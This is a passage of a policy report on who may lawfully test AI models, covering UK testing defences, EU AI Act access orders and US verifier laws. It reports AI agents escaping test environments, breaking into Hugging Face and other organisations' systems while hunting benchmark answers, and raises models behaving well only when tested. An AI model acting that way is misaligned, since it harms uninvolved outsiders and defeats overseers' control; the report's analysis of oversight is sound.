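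### When a safety test would be a crime

Testers can lawfully attack a bank's systems with the bank's permission, but a developer's permission doesn't make it lawful to generate child sexual abuse material when testing an image generator. British law makes it a crime to create or possess such images, including realistic ones made by AI. A tester may therefore commit a serious offence if the generator's safeguard fails during the test.

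The Home Office wrote in the UK government's *Delegated powers memorandum* (2025) that the law either prevented companies from running these tests or exposed them to significant legal risk. Developers therefore could not check whether their safeguards worked. The Internet Watch Foundation, a charity that finds and helps remove child abuse images online, described the same difficulty in *AI imagery getting more 'extreme' as IWF welcomes new rules* (2025). The charity had received 426 reports of AI-generated abuse material in the first ten months of 2025, up from 199 in the same period of 2024.

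The government first proposed a power to authorise tests of tools built for making child abuse images. In November 2025 it replaced this with a broader one that covers any technology and other illegal material, such as extreme pornography and intimate images made without consent. Parliament passed it as section 111 of the Act. An authorised person may investigate whether someone has made or adapted a technology to produce the illegal material, or test whether it can be used to do so. The second purpose covers image generators that nobody designed for abuse.

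Section 111 came into force on 29 June 2026, but it only lets ministers create defences through regulations, which both Houses of Parliament must approve. Ministers do not appear to have made any such regulations by early December 2026. Until they do, testers have no defence under section 111 and face much the same legal risk as before.

Once regulations exist, ministers will be able to authorise particular testers. The UK government's *New law to tackle AI child abuse images at source* mentions AI developers and charities such as the Internet Watch Foundation as possible testers. According to the memorandum, ministers could also authorise people in government departments, which could presumably include AISI's staff. Parliament will not vote on individual authorisations, because the government wants to add testers and change their conditions quickly.

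Ministers may attach conditions to an authorisation, change them, or suspend or withdraw the authorisation. The Act does not specify the conditions. According to The Independent's *Law change set to allow AI testing*, the government planned to ask experts in AI and child safety to design protections for sensitive data and ways to stop illegal images from leaking. Testers may have to pay fees to cover the government's costs of authorising and monitoring them. These fees could discourage a small charity, though they would matter little to a large developer.

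The regulations may also make it an offence to breach a condition, punishable only by a fine. They will need to specify whether a tester who breaches a condition also loses the defence. Losing it could matter far more than the fine, because the tester might then be prosecuted for the images themselves. If a minor record-keeping mistake could lead to that prosecution, careful organisations might decide not to test.

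Section 112 lists the offences that the defence can cover, separately for England and Wales, Scotland, and Northern Ireland. They include:

- making, distributing or possessing indecent images of children;
- possessing extreme pornography, or images of strangulation;
- publishing obscene material or sending indecent messages over a public network;
- creating or sharing intimate images without consent, which the list for England and Wales covers most fully;
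- possessing a guide to child sexual abuse;
- making, possessing or supplying an AI tool built to generate child abuse images.

The last of these is a new offence under the same Act, with a maximum sentence of five years. It was not yet in force in August 2026. Once it is, a tester could commit a crime just by keeping a copy of such a tool to study. The intelligence agencies and Ofcom, the communications regulator, have their own defences. The UK government's *Crime and Policing Act 2026* (2026), a factsheet on child abuse material, presents the testing power as a way for other organisations to possess these tools for a proper purpose.

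The list omits two other offences that the Act creates, concerning pornographic images of sex between relatives and of sexual activity with a child under 16. A realistic AI image could fall within either. Some such images would also break laws already on the list, but a tester would need protection from every offence an image might involve. Ministers can extend the list by regulation.

### Permission without a duty to test

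The NSPCC, a children's charity, welcomed the proposal but said the law must make these tests compulsory. Section 111 does not require developers to test their models or let anyone else test them, so even an authorised charity has no right to see a model before its release. The developer can also be the authorised tester, in which case no outsider need take part.

The criticism is fair, although a compulsory test would also have needed some protection from the criminal law, because running it could otherwise send a developer's staff to prison. Permission may also be enough for companies that were willing to test but held back because of the legal risk. The BBC's *UK seeking to curb AI child sex abuse imagery with tougher testing* describes authorised testers checking a model before its release, which would let the developer fix a fault before anyone could exploit it. But a legal defence makes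 no difference to a company that has poor safeguards and no wish to improve them, because the company won't use it.

Another part of the Act gives some companies a reason to test. Since June 2026 it has been an offence to make or supply a tool for creating fake intimate images, such as an app that "undresses" people in photographs. Defendants can avoid conviction by proving they took all reasonable steps to stop people from using the tool without the consent of the person shown, and test records would help to prove this. However, the offence applies only if a reasonable person would think the tool was made or supplied for creating such images, so it probably doesn't cover most general image generators.

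### What a general AI mandate could borrow

CBEST's most useful feature for AI is its division of labour. The regulator decides when to test and approves the scope, accredited companies run the tests, and the firm being tested pays. This lets a public body oversee more tests than its own staff could run. The regulator also sees draft reports and tracks the fixes, which AISI can do only while a developer cooperates.

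The "leg up" would also transfer well. OpenAI did much the same for AISI when it switched off individual defences. A mandate could require this in the test plan so that testers didn't have to negotiate for it each time. It could also copy CBEST's rule on technical details. A regulator deciding whether a developer must repair a safeguard needs to know what the testers achieved and how hard it was, but may not need the exact prompts.

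CBEST works partly because banks have a lot to lose by refusing. A bank needs a licence, employs staff in Britain and deals with its supervisors all year round, whereas an AI developer can release a model without a licence. The Indian Express describes Britain as home to no major AI developers, although Google DeepMind, which is American-owned, has its headquarters in London. A letter like the one that starts a CBEST test would put much less pressure on a company with few British assets and no British regulator.

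Banks also have a stronger interest in the results than AI developers do. A bank loses money and customers when an attack succeeds, so the test helps it protect itself. If someone uses an AI model to plan an attack, most of the harm falls on other people. The developer's reputation may suffer, but that is a weaker reason to spend months on a repair or delay a profitable release. An AI regulator would therefore probably need firmer powers over repairs than CBEST's agreed plan provides.

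The targets also differ. Bank testers know which service they are attacking and what would count as success, such as gaining control of a payment system. A general-purpose model has no fixed list of uses. Its testers can define some dangerous results in advance, including help with a biological weapon or a cyberattack, but they can't assume that those cover everything worth finding. Some of the weaknesses they find may also have no lasting fix. A bank can remove passwords from a shared folder, but a repaired model may still be vulnerable to a new jailbreak.

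CBEST's timetable would also be hard to apply to AI, because its attack phase alone is far longer than AISI sometimes gets with a new model. Banks can allow that much time because they keep operating during the test, but a developer waiting to release a model would lose sales and perhaps its lead over competitors. An AI mandate could begin with a shorter test before release and continue testing afterwards, though some faults would then emerge only once the public was using the model.

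Tests of AI agents carry a further risk because the agents can act against outsiders. In a bank test, the institution under attack has agreed to the test, and its own staff can stop it. The agents that got out of control in AISI's tests acted against outsiders who had agreed to nothing and whom a developer's consent can't cover. An AI mandate would therefore need stricter rules on keeping agents away from the open internet than CBEST needs for human testers.

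The technology testing defence reduces some of the risks to others by making testers answerable to the state. Ministers can choose who may test, set conditions on how testers handle illegal material, and withdraw permission from those who are careless. The same approach could suit other tests whose results would be dangerous if leaked, such as attempts to get weapon instructions from a model. But the present power covers only offences involving obscene, abusive or intimate material. It doesn't protect someone who breaks into a computer, and it doesn't override a developer's terms of use.

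For most frontier models, access is a greater obstacle to outside testers than the criminal law on images. Section 166 comes closer to solving the access problem because it lets a regulator appoint an outside expert, require cooperation and charge the company. Adapting it to AI would mean adding a right to attack the model, because a report based on interviews and documents could miss a weakness that only an attack would expose. A regulator would also be needed to use the power, and no existing British regulator supervises frontier developers as the PRA supervises banks.

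## How can the European Commission send outside experts to test a model?

Unlike Britain, the EU has a regulator for frontier developers that can legally require them to give outside testers access to their models. Under Article 92 of the AI Act, the European Commission can evaluate a general-purpose AI model itself or appoint independent experts to do so, and it can order the developer to provide access and fine it for refusing. The Commission has held this power since 2 August 2026 and does not appear to have used it by early December. Its officials accept that the Act does not normally cover a model still being tested in the developer's laboratory, so the power mainly applies to models already on the European market.

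### What developers must do themselves

The Act puts the first duty to test on developers. Article 55 applies to general-purpose models with "systemic risk", meaning they could cause harm on a large scale. The European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* gives cyberattacks, chemical and biological incidents and loss of control as examples. Providers must evaluate these models, including through adversarial testing, the Act's term for red teaming. They must also reduce the risks they find, secure the model and report serious incidents to the AI Office. According to Mondaq's *EU AI Act Obligations For GPAI Models Now Applicable*, a company counts as a provider, wherever it is based, if it puts a model on the EU market under its own name.

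Article 55 does not mention outside testers. In the European Commission's *Requirements for qualified independent external evaluators of General-Purpose AI models* (2026), the AI Office treats outside evaluation as a key part of the general duty to assess and reduce systemic risks, and relies on the Code of Practice for the details. This legal basis is less direct than Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's executive vice-president for technology, suggested in November, when she told Portuguese journalists that the Act obliges developers of very capable models to use external experts, according to ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA* (2026).

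Companies that sign the Code's safety chapter agree to have qualified independent evaluators test their models, as well as testing them in-house. A company can skip the outside test only if the model is no riskier than one that has already been through the process, or if the company searched early for qualified evaluators and found none. In the second case, it must allow for the extra uncertainty when it decides whether the risk is acceptable.

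The Code is voluntary. Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Mistral AI and OpenAI are among the signatories listed in Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?*, but Meta did not sign, according to Tech Policy Press' *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators*. A company that has not signed must still comply with Article 55, but could argue that red teaming by its own staff is enough.

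Even under the Code, the developer picks the evaluators. The AI Office therefore wants to score evaluators on their qualifications and independence, and it discussed a proposal with experts from 19 organisations in July 2026. Evaluators would need to know the field where the danger lies, have the skills to test for it, and be free of the developer's managerial, financial or operational influence. TVN24's *Unia Europejska chce zaostrzyć nadzór nad sztuczną inteligencją* reports that Virkkunen said the Commission had also sent developers guidance on running external evaluations, because advanced models take more expertise and time to assess.

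### From questions to an evaluation

If reports suggested that a model on sale in Europe could help unskilled people break into hospital computers, the AI Office would probably begin by talking to the developer. The European Commission's *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations* describes such "technical compliance dialogues" as a first tool of choice, with formal powers for when talking is not enough.

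If the talks fail, the Commission can send a request for information under Article 91. It can ask for the technical documents that the Act requires developers to keep, and for anything else it needs to check that they are meeting their duties. According to Mondaq, the request must state its legal basis and purpose, specify the information, set a deadline and warn of fines for incorrect, incomplete or misleading answers. In the hospital case, the Commission might ask for the results of the developer's cyber tests, the names of any outside evaluators and its records of misuse. These would help only if the developer had looked for the problem, because a company that never tested for hospital break-ins would have no results to hand over.

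An evaluation under Article 92 can fill that gap. The AI Office must first consult the AI Board, on which the member states sit, and it needs one of the two grounds set out in the European Commission's *Article 92*:

- It can check whether the provider is meeting its duties, if the information gathered under Article 91 is insufficient.
- It can investigate systemic risks at EU level, "in particular" after a qualified alert from the Act's scientific panel.

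The compliance ground covers any general-purpose model, but the Commission must first have tried to get the information in writing. This spares a cooperative developer an intrusive test. The systemic-risk ground covers only the most capable models and doesn't require a written request first, presumably because a serious danger may not leave time for one. The words "in particular" mean that the AI Office does not have to wait for an alert.

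The scientific panel is a group of up to 60 independent experts, mostly academics, who advise the AI Office. It can issue a qualified alert, a formal warning that a model may pose a risk across the EU. *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2025/454* (2025), which sets the panel's rules, requires a simple majority of members to approve an alert because it can have serious consequences for the developer. If a third of the members agree, the panel can also ask the Commission to send a request for information. The Commission may refuse if the request is unnecessary or would put trade secrets at risk.

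Before it demands access, the AI Office may hold a "structured dialogue" with the developer about the developer's internal tests, safeguards and other precautions. The experts can then focus on what the developer has not tried, and a convincing answer might make the test unnecessary. The dialogue is optional, so a developer cannot delay a test by prolonging it.

### What an access order can demand

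An access order is a binding decision requiring a developer to open a model to testers by a set date and on set terms. It must give the Commission's reasons and state the fines for refusal. The Act provides for access through APIs, the interfaces that let other software send queries to a model, or through "further appropriate technical means and tools, including source code". A developer could have argued for months about what this wording covers. The Commission settled many of the details in its *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026), which came into force on 10 August 2026.

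Article 2 of the regulation lets the Commission demand the model's weights, its source code and access to the computers that run it. Experts may inspect and change the model's internal state while it runs. The Commission can ask for every level of access that the developer's own employees have, so experts don't have to rely on the developer's description of the model.

The access must suit the purpose of the test. Experts might need only ordinary queries and a version of the model without refusal training to find out whether a user can get advice on hacking a hospital despite the safeguards. They would have a better case for requesting access to the weights if they suspected that the model behaved well only when it detected that it was being tested. This condition gives a developer grounds to resist an excessive demand. Goyal and colleagues likewise found that the most useful level of access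 depends on what the testers are looking for.

The Act mentions source code but not weights, so a developer might still argue that the Commission has given itself more power than the legislators allowed. The Commission's reading seems more sensible, since the source code of a large model reveals little about its behaviour without the weights, but no one has yet challenged it in court.

The order may also set minimum standards for the speed and capacity of the connection. Attackers often succeed only after many attempts, and a slow connection could leave the experts time for only a few, even if the developer granted full access. The regulation forbids technical or other constraints that materially impede the test. Automatic account bans, which OpenAI had to switch off for AISI, would probably count as such constraints.

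The Commission can make the developer switch off logging of the experts' activity to the extent that the test's integrity and confidentiality require. Otherwise the developer could read the experts' prompts and, as Casper and colleagues warned, correct only the model's answers to them. But logs also help a company notice theft or misuse of its model, and they could settle a later dispute over what the experts did. A log kept by the Commission would serve both sides, but the regulation does not provide for one.

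The Commission sets the deadline for giving access case by case under Article 13, weighing the need for speed against the developer's right to be heard. It can grant an extension if the developer gives good reasons before the deadline. In an emergency, the Commission could move much faster than British regulators do in a CBEST test, but developers know less than banks do about what to prepare for.

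### How the Commission chooses the experts

Article 4 of the regulation gives the Commission several ways to find experts. It can publish an open call, which allows newcomers to apply but takes time. It can use such a call to build a standing list, then appoint people from it without another competition. It can also appoint members of the scientific panel directly, or hire experts through ordinary public procurement, which would suit a large job that needs a whole firm. The list and the panel would be the quickest routes for a dangerous model already in public use.

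A drawback of using the panel is that a member could vote for an alert about a model and then be assigned to test it. Someone who has already called a model dangerous may find it hard to report that nothing is wrong. The panel's rules require the Commission to check whether an evaluation would compromise a member's current work for the panel and, if so, to reassign that work. This protects the panel's work but does not make the test more impartial. The Commission could avoid the problem by choosing a member who had no part in the alert.

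Under Article 3, the Commission must consider an expert's links with AI providers, including shared owners, managers, staff or resources. It must also consider the expert's contracts with the developer under test, or with any other provider, over at least the 12 months before the evaluation. Contracts with rivals matter because a tester paid by one might gain from a damaging finding. The Commission must also consider its own earlier appointments of the expert, probably because a tester who depends on the regulator for work has a reason to please it. Each expert signs a declaration of interest, which must cover relevant interests of close family members.

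A past contract with a provider does not automatically disqualify anyone. A strict ban would exclude organisations such as METR and Apollo Research, which learned much of what they know about frontier models by working with the companies that make them. The drawback is that much depends on the Commission's judgement in each case. The rule is stricter for members of the scientific panel, who may not, during their two-year term, work for a provider or have a contract with one that could affect their independence.

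Before appointing an expert, the Commission must also assess whether the expert can keep the developer's information secure. Leaked business documents would hurt the developer, and leaked model weights could also hurt other people, because anyone who obtained them could run the model without its safeguards. Experts must maintain their security measures throughout the appointment, and the EU's rules on professional secrecy bind them even after it ends.

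The developer can object to an expert who it thinks lacks the required independence or expertise, but it cannot veto the appointment. The Commission may end the appointment if the objection "manifestly and unequivocally" proves that the expert lacks either, or if the expert's circumstances change or security lapses. A lower standard of proof would let a developer delay a test by challenging one expert after another. Under the current standard, though, a reasonable but unproven doubt may not be enough to remove an expert.

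The European Commission's regulation sets few rules for the experts once they start work. It prescribes no method or minimum length for a test, and it does not require anyone to publish the results. If the experts find a serious risk, the Commission has separate powers to demand repairs or restrict the model.

### What the Commission has done so far

Events in spring 2026 show why the Commission wanted a right of access. In May, OpenAI offered to let it examine GPT-5.5 Cyber, but four or five meetings with Anthropic had not given it access to Mythos, according to The Decoder's *The EU wants to regulate AI*. The EU's cybersecurity agency, ENISA, needed months of negotiation before it could test Mythos, AFP reported in Boursorama's *L'Europe peut-elle vraiment protéger ses citoyens des dérives de l'IA?*. Virkkunen promised that access would be mandatory "where necessary" from August, according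 to Agence Europe's *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission’s AI Office*. According to the same article, 40 people at the AI Office worked on AI safety. That is well under half the number of technical staff at AISI.

The Commission sent its first formal requests for information in late August, on the 29th according to Mondaq. One set, covering security, monitoring after release, and the use of outside evaluators, went to about ten developers of the most advanced models, including OpenAI, Anthropic and some Chinese companies. The other set, on copyright and training data, went to about 20 companies, by Virkkunen's count. Some developers received no request because the Commission was already in close dialogue with them, according to Nemko Digital's *EU AI Act Enforcement Starts With AI Lab Security Requests* (2026).

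Every company had replied to the safety questions by early November, but by then the Commission was more worried about escaped agents. The OpenAI agents that broke into Hugging Face had used an unknown software flaw to get out of their test environment, and they were looking for the answers to the benchmark they were taking. Anthropic then checked more than 140,000 of its own test runs and found three cases in which Claude models had entered other organisations' systems, after a configuration error left the test environment connected to the internet. Hardwareluxx's *Hugging-Face-Hack* describes both companies' incidents.

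OpenAI and Anthropic told the Commission about these incidents before they became public, officials said in The Indian Express' *EU in talks with OpenAI, Anthropic after rogue AI agent hacks*. The companies also voluntarily handed over documents, which the AI Office found insufficient, according to a Euronews report cited in Constantin (2026), *‘AI must remain under human direction’*. On 6 November the AI Office sent both companies more questions. According to Diário de Notícias' *Bruxelas quer mais explicações da OpenAI e da Anthropic*, it wanted to know how many incidents there had been, which had happened in Europe, which models had caused them and what the companies had changed since.

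The scientific panel helped write the questions, according to the European Commission's *AI Act scientific panel holds second regular meeting* (2026). *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) notes that the Commission also asked about reports that new frontier models are becoming harder to monitor.

Virkkunen admitted that the Commission had learned of some incidents from the press, and said that companies sometimes did not know what their own agents were doing. If she is right, information requests cannot reveal every incident, because companies cannot report what they have not noticed. Outside experts with access to the model might notice incidents that the company missed.

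Even so, no Article 92 evaluation appears to have begun. In early December a spokesperson said the Commission had "only sent requests for information" to the two companies and was assessing the replies, though several news outlets described it as "investigating" them. Bloomberg's *Anthropic, OpenAI Face Formal EU Probes Over AI Agent Escapes* quotes the remark and reports, from unnamed sources, that the Commission planned to open formal proceedings in December or January. The Commission can order a test before or after it opens proceedings, but it may not need one here, since testing a model in January would reveal little about how a laboratory had set up its computers in July. Documents and interviews would probably be more useful.

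In an open letter that Uuk summarises, The Future Society and other groups complained that the most demanding duties rest on developers' own declarations. They urged EU leaders to build the capacity to verify those declarations, and wanted the Commission to follow its questions with evaluations and, if necessary, fines and removal from the market. The complaint is reasonable because a developer's answers depend on the quality of its own tests. But the Commission's powers were only four months old in early December, and an evaluation by too few staff could miss serious faults and wrongly clear the developer.

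The European Commission has invited tenders for technical assistance to its AI Office on AI safety, and one part of the contract covers evaluating the safety and security of AI agents. The Commission has published few details about where its experts would run these tests. They could work on the developer's computers, but if they took a copy of the model's weights, they would need their own secure machines. Tests of agents would also need an environment the agents could not escape, and OpenAI, Anthropic and AISI all failed to ensure this in 2026.

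### Does the Act cover models before release?

The Act does not cover research, testing or development done before a model goes on the market, unless the testing takes place in real-world conditions. Legislators wanted developers to be able to experiment without first satisfying a regulator. The Hugging Face break-in happened during an internal test, so some lawyers argue that the Act does not apply to it. Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) brought the dispute to public attention in October.

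Four members of the European Parliament, including Brando Benifei, one of the Act's main architects, read the exclusion in much the same way and want to change it. They complained that it leaves people and companies in Europe at the mercy of dangerous experiments.

A Commission official said the Commission would not apply the rules during the test phase, but that the Act applies if a model gets out and affects the EU market, as in the Hugging Face case. Punto Informatico, which quotes the statement in *Commissione europea avvia indagine su Anthropic e OpenAI*, expects legal clashes over it. Thomas Regnier, a Commission spokesman, gave AFP a similar answer and cited cyberattacks as an example of such an effect.

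This fits the purpose of the exclusion better than its wording. It makes sense to exclude contained experiments, and an experiment that breaks into another company's servers is no longer contained. But the exclusion depends on whether the model is on the market, and escaping doesn't put it there. The exception for real-world testing doesn't help much either, because it seems meant for planned trials. A company that challenged the Commission in court would have a serious argument.

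The Commission may be able to avoid that argument. OpenAI and Anthropic already sell other models in the EU and must manage those models' risks. If a model involved in an incident was already on sale, the exclusion would be a much weaker defence, which may be one reason the Commission asked which models were responsible. Bloomberg's sources also suggested that the incidents could count as a failure to assess risks during internal research. Some duties start before release. For example, a provider must notify the Commission as soon as it knows it is developing one of the most advanced models.

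None of these arguments would let the Commission send experts to attack a well-contained model the week before its launch. AISI often tests models at that stage by agreement. The EU instead relies on developers to arrange their own tests before release, and it can order an independent test from the first day of sale. That may be early enough for a model that runs on the developer's servers, since the developer can still repair or withdraw it, but it is too late for an open-weight model because people will already have copies.

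The Commission might not be able to send experts to test a model that a developer keeps for its own use. The AI Office is considering this problem. The European Commission's *Call for participants* (2026) announces a workshop in January 2027 on "embedded evaluations", in which outside evaluators work inside a company for an extended period with much the same access as its employees. The organisers ask whether that access should include internal-only models, and on what grounds a developer could redact or delay the evaluators' report. As the Commission now reads the Act, evaluators could examine such a model only with the developer's consent, unless the model had already escaped.

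## Who should choose, license and pay the testers?

A developer that hires its own tester can pick a lenient one, while a government that tests with its own staff can tone down or exaggerate the results for political reasons. The best compromise is probably for a public body to assign a licensed tester and charge the developer for the work. No US AI law appears to do this yet, but in November 2026 a report for California's governor recommended that the state consider it.

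American officials and legislators have tried or proposed most of the possible arrangements:

| Arrangement | Who picks the tester | Who pays | Closest US example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Government staff run the test | The agency | Taxpayers | CAISI's voluntary tests |
| Government appoints outsiders | A public body | Taxpayers or a common fund | None for AI, though the European Commission has this power |
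| Developer hires from a licensed list | The developer | The developer | The FRONTIER Act, a federal bill; California's SB 813, which is voluntary |
| State assigns a licensed tester | A public body | The developer | California's proposal of November 2026 |

### Testing by government staff

CAISI tests frontier models under voluntary agreements with their developers, and Hatheway notes that it concentrates on national security risks. Sexton (2026) points out in *Check Before Launch*, a memo for the think tank Third Way, that a developer can submit a model before release but can also withdraw at any time.

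No federal order in 2026 appears to have made testing compulsory. President Trump's executive order of 2 June let developers decide whether to submit their models, and neither the August testing framework nor the September accord created a legal duty.

Yet on 12 June the government issued an export control directive that effectively suspended access to Anthropic's Fable 5 worldwide. According to Sexton, the directive came after another company found a jailbreak and told officials who had taken no part in earlier safety tests, not after a systematic evaluation. The government later lifted the restrictions without explaining what had changed. Because Anthropic had fallen out with the Department of War, Sexton asks whether the government would have treated OpenAI's GPT-5.5, which had similar abilities, the same way.

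None of this proves that officials were punishing Anthropic, but without published reasons nobody outside the government can rule it out. A president could press government testers to exaggerate a fault in a disfavoured company's model or to play one down in a favoured company's. Critics already fear the second at CAISI, because its officials report informally to a White House office. A duty to publish the reasons for each decision would make such interference harder to hide.

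Industry can influence government testers too. In May 2026 the White House was considering a working group of executives and officials to design its review of new models. Hatheway objected that a group designed with the companies under review would not be independent. She also reports that nearly 70 per cent of new AI PhDs go straight into the private sector. A government tester may therefore hope for a job with the developer under test. However, a civil servant's salary doesn't depend on any developer's goodwill.

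Government staff have a clear advantage in getting classified information, such as how a hostile state plans its cyberattacks. Their main handicap is a lack of money. Sexton put CAISI's budget at $15 million, more than the $10 million AP reported in November, and considers even that too little for systematic testing. He wants Congress to provide at least $100 million a year. He also worries about speed, because developers release frontier models every few months, while agencies such as the Food and Drug Administration can take years to decide.

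### Outsiders chosen by the government

If the government appoints outside experts, it doesn't need to employ every specialist itself, and developers can't reward a favorable report with another contract. But officials who want a particular answer could choose experts whose opinions they already know, reward favorable reports with more work, or stop appointing experts who embarrass them. Open calls and declarations of interest, like those in the European Commission's rules, would reduce that risk.

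Public funding also leaves testers exposed to budget cuts. *SB 813* (2026), an analysis for California legislators by the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, describes an alternative that Anthropic suggested in a June 2026 policy framework. The company proposed pooled funding, alongside government money, so that no evaluator would depend financially on any one developer. For instance, developers could all pay into a fund that pays the evaluators. A public body would need to run the fund, because developers in charge of it could still agree to prefer undemanding evaluators.

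The same framework would let evaluators publish their disagreements with a developer's risk report and any concerns about how the developer behaved during the review. They would have to protect confidential information but would otherwise be mostly free to write what they liked. This freedom may matter as much to their independence as who pays them, since a developer gains less by pressuring a tester who can make the pressure public. Anthropic would be subject to these rules, so its support carries more weight than it would if they applied only to its rivals.

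### California's rules for private testers

On 9 September 2026 Governor Gavin Newsom signed two laws on private testers. SB 813 creates an official status for organisations that assess the risks of AI models, and AB 1405 sets up a public registry of AI auditors.

US laws and bills, including SB 813, use the term "independent verification organization" (here, "verifier") for a private body that the state licenses or designates to assess AI models. The enacted text of SB 813, reproduced in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), gives California's Government Operations Agency until 1 January 2028 to write the application requirements and the criteria for designation, but sets no date for designating the first verifier. Newsom soon issued an executive order requiring the agency to publish the requirements and criteria by 1 May 2027, according to Asianet Newsable's *California Governor Gavin Newsom Moves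 To Push Independent Oversight* (2026).

The law requires the agency to consider whether an applicant can manage conflicts of interest and stay free of the developer's control. A verifier may charge the developer reasonable market rates, but it may not accept terms that tie its pay to the result. Suppose a verifier earns $2 million a year from one developer. It must receive the same fee whether its report is harsh or favorable, but the developer can hire someone else next year, so the verifier still has an incentive to please the developer to win repeat business.

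Each verifier must report annually to the agency and the legislature any changes to its funding that bear on its independence. The agency must also write procedures for suspending or removing verifiers that take account of conflicts of interest, false statements and cybersecurity lapses.

No developer has to hire a verifier. *Newsom Signs McNerney’s Landmark Bill to Assess Artificial Intelligence Safety Risks*, a press release from the office of the law's author, Sen. Jerry McNerney, calls the framework voluntary. If someone sues over harm caused by a model, the court can treat an audit done to the law's standards as relevant but not conclusive evidence. That could encourage developers to have their models tested, but it also gives them a reason to shop for a favourable audit.

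AB 1405 is stricter about who may do the work. From 1 January 2029, nobody may sell or conduct a "covered AI audit" in California without registering. The enacted text in CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026) includes these independence rules:

- An auditor may not take a job if it has a financial, business, employment or other interest that would reasonably be expected to impair its independence. Reasonable pay for the audit does not count as such an interest.
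- An auditor may not assess its own work, such as a safeguard it helped the developer design.
- Nobody working on an audit may seek, negotiate or accept employment with the developer while it is under way.
- A firm may not assign anyone who, in the previous 12 months, worked for the developer with material responsibility for the subject of the audit.

An earlier draft would also have barred auditors from joining a developer within 12 months of auditing it. The legislature dropped that ban, so an auditor can discuss a job with the developer as soon as the audit ends. A year's wait would have made it harder for auditors to get a well-paid job by writing a lenient report, but it might also have discouraged specialists from becoming auditors in such a small field.

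Licensed accountants can follow their profession's independence rules instead. All auditors must let their employees report misconduct to the state. The agency can investigate an auditor and remove it from the registry after giving notice and a chance to fix the problem. The accounting profession's own board investigates licensed accountants.

The registry may not cover much red teaming, because it applies to audits of the internal controls a company needs to comply with state law. An inspector who checks whether a developer followed its published safety plan would probably need to register. A team trying to get weapon instructions out of the same developer's model might not, unless a law required the safeguard it was attacking. The auditor delivers its report to the developer, and AB 1405 does not require anyone to publish it. The report must list any gaps in the auditor's access or evidence,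 which would help a court or regulator that later obtained the report recognise a superficial audit.

Registration could be expensive. The agency estimated that an earlier version of the scheme would cost $5 million to $10 million a year, according to the Senate Committee on Appropriations' *AB 1405* (2025). That is roughly CAISI's entire budget. If 50 auditors registered and their fees had to cover the lower figure, each would pay $100,000 a year. A large accounting firm could easily afford that, but a small non-profit might not be able to.

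### The FRONTIER Act

The FRONTIER Act would make a voluntary arrangement like SB 813's mandatory under federal law. Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, introduced the bill with other members on 23 July 2026. The *Section-by-Section Summary* from Trahan's office sets out its main provisions.

The bill would require frontier developers with more than $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in AI development spending to have an annual independent audit of their compliance with the law. Those with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in spending would also have to retain a licensed verifier to assess continuously whether their precautions were adequate. Representative Scott Franklin, a co-sponsor, expects the bill to affect only a "handful of companies", according to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to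 set national rules for advanced AI* (2026).

A new official in the Department of Commerce would license the verifiers. An earlier draft gave that job to CAISI, which also tests models. A verifier could see a developer's unredacted records and assessments at any time. If it concluded that a model posed an imminent catastrophic risk, it would have 72 hours to refer the matter to the commerce secretary. A developer that broke the verification rules could face a penalty of up to $1 million per violation per day.

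The developer would still choose its verifier, and because so few companies would be required to buy verification, losing one customer could cost a verifier a large share of its income. The verifier would also have to judge precautions adequate if a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk, and reasonable people could disagree widely about both. A verifier that wanted to keep its customer could therefore take an optimistic view of the benefits without writing anything false.

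Fathom (2026), the non-profit that sponsored SB 813, nevertheless believes that verifiers will improve their methods as they compete for work, and that the government can revoke the licence of one whose judgements prove wrong. This could work well for common faults. If a verifier approves a safeguard and users defeat it the following week, everyone can see the mistake. But catastrophes are rare, so a careless verifier could keep a clean record for years. Fathom itself wants the government to have more ways to make companies close gaps before a catastrophe is imminent.

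The bill partly addresses this by requiring the Comptroller General, who heads the Government Accountability Office, to report to Congress each year on the market for verifiers and their independence from the AI industry. The report could show, for example, that two developers supplied most of one verifier's income. But it would only make recommendations, and Congress would have to act on them.

Sexton raises a different objection. Neither the FRONTIER Act nor the earlier draft requires anyone to decide, before a model reaches the public, whether it should be released. Verifiers can't block a release, so even a cautious verifier depends on the commerce secretary, a political appointee, to do it.

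Illinois relies more on disclosure. Its SB 315 makes developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue hire an outside auditor each year, but only to audit compliance. The auditor must describe how it manages conflicts of interest and declare any that its staff have. The state's attorney general can read the full report, and the public gets a summary. OpenAI and Anthropic supported the measure.

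The FRONTIER Act had not become law by early December. *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026) reports that in mid-September the bill was before the House Energy and Commerce Committee, and Obernolte hoped for a hearing in November. He thought it might be part of a larger package ready for a vote in December. If it doesn't pass before the new Congress begins in January 2027, its supporters will have to reintroduce it.

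### How money affects independence

At a California Senate hearing in October 2026, Rif Saurous of METR said that auditors were "under soft pressure to maintain good relationships" with AI companies so that the companies would keep working with them, CalMatters reports. Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who wrote AB 1405, sees a possible conflict of interest in evaluators' contracts with the companies they assess, according to Jefferson Public Radio's *‘Evaluators’ are supposed to keep AI from killing us all. No pressure* (2026). In September 2026, more than 200 researchers and evaluators signed a letter supporting standards for their profession.

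Saurous's remark is good evidence that the pressure exists, since METR gains nothing by admitting to it. It doesn't prove that METR or anyone else has changed a finding. But a tester can yield to pressure without lying. A lenient red team can try only the obvious attacks for two days and truthfully report that it found nothing.

Testers may also depend on developers for computing. METR's investigation of the Hugging Face break-in used about $400,000 of free credits from OpenAI for its models, according to the Office of Sen. Jerry McNerney's *California is deciding who may verify AI*. The investigators used the credits to run a model from the same family as one that took part in the attack. This raises a technical concern as well as a financial one, because a model that helps with an investigation might share the faults of the agents under investigation.

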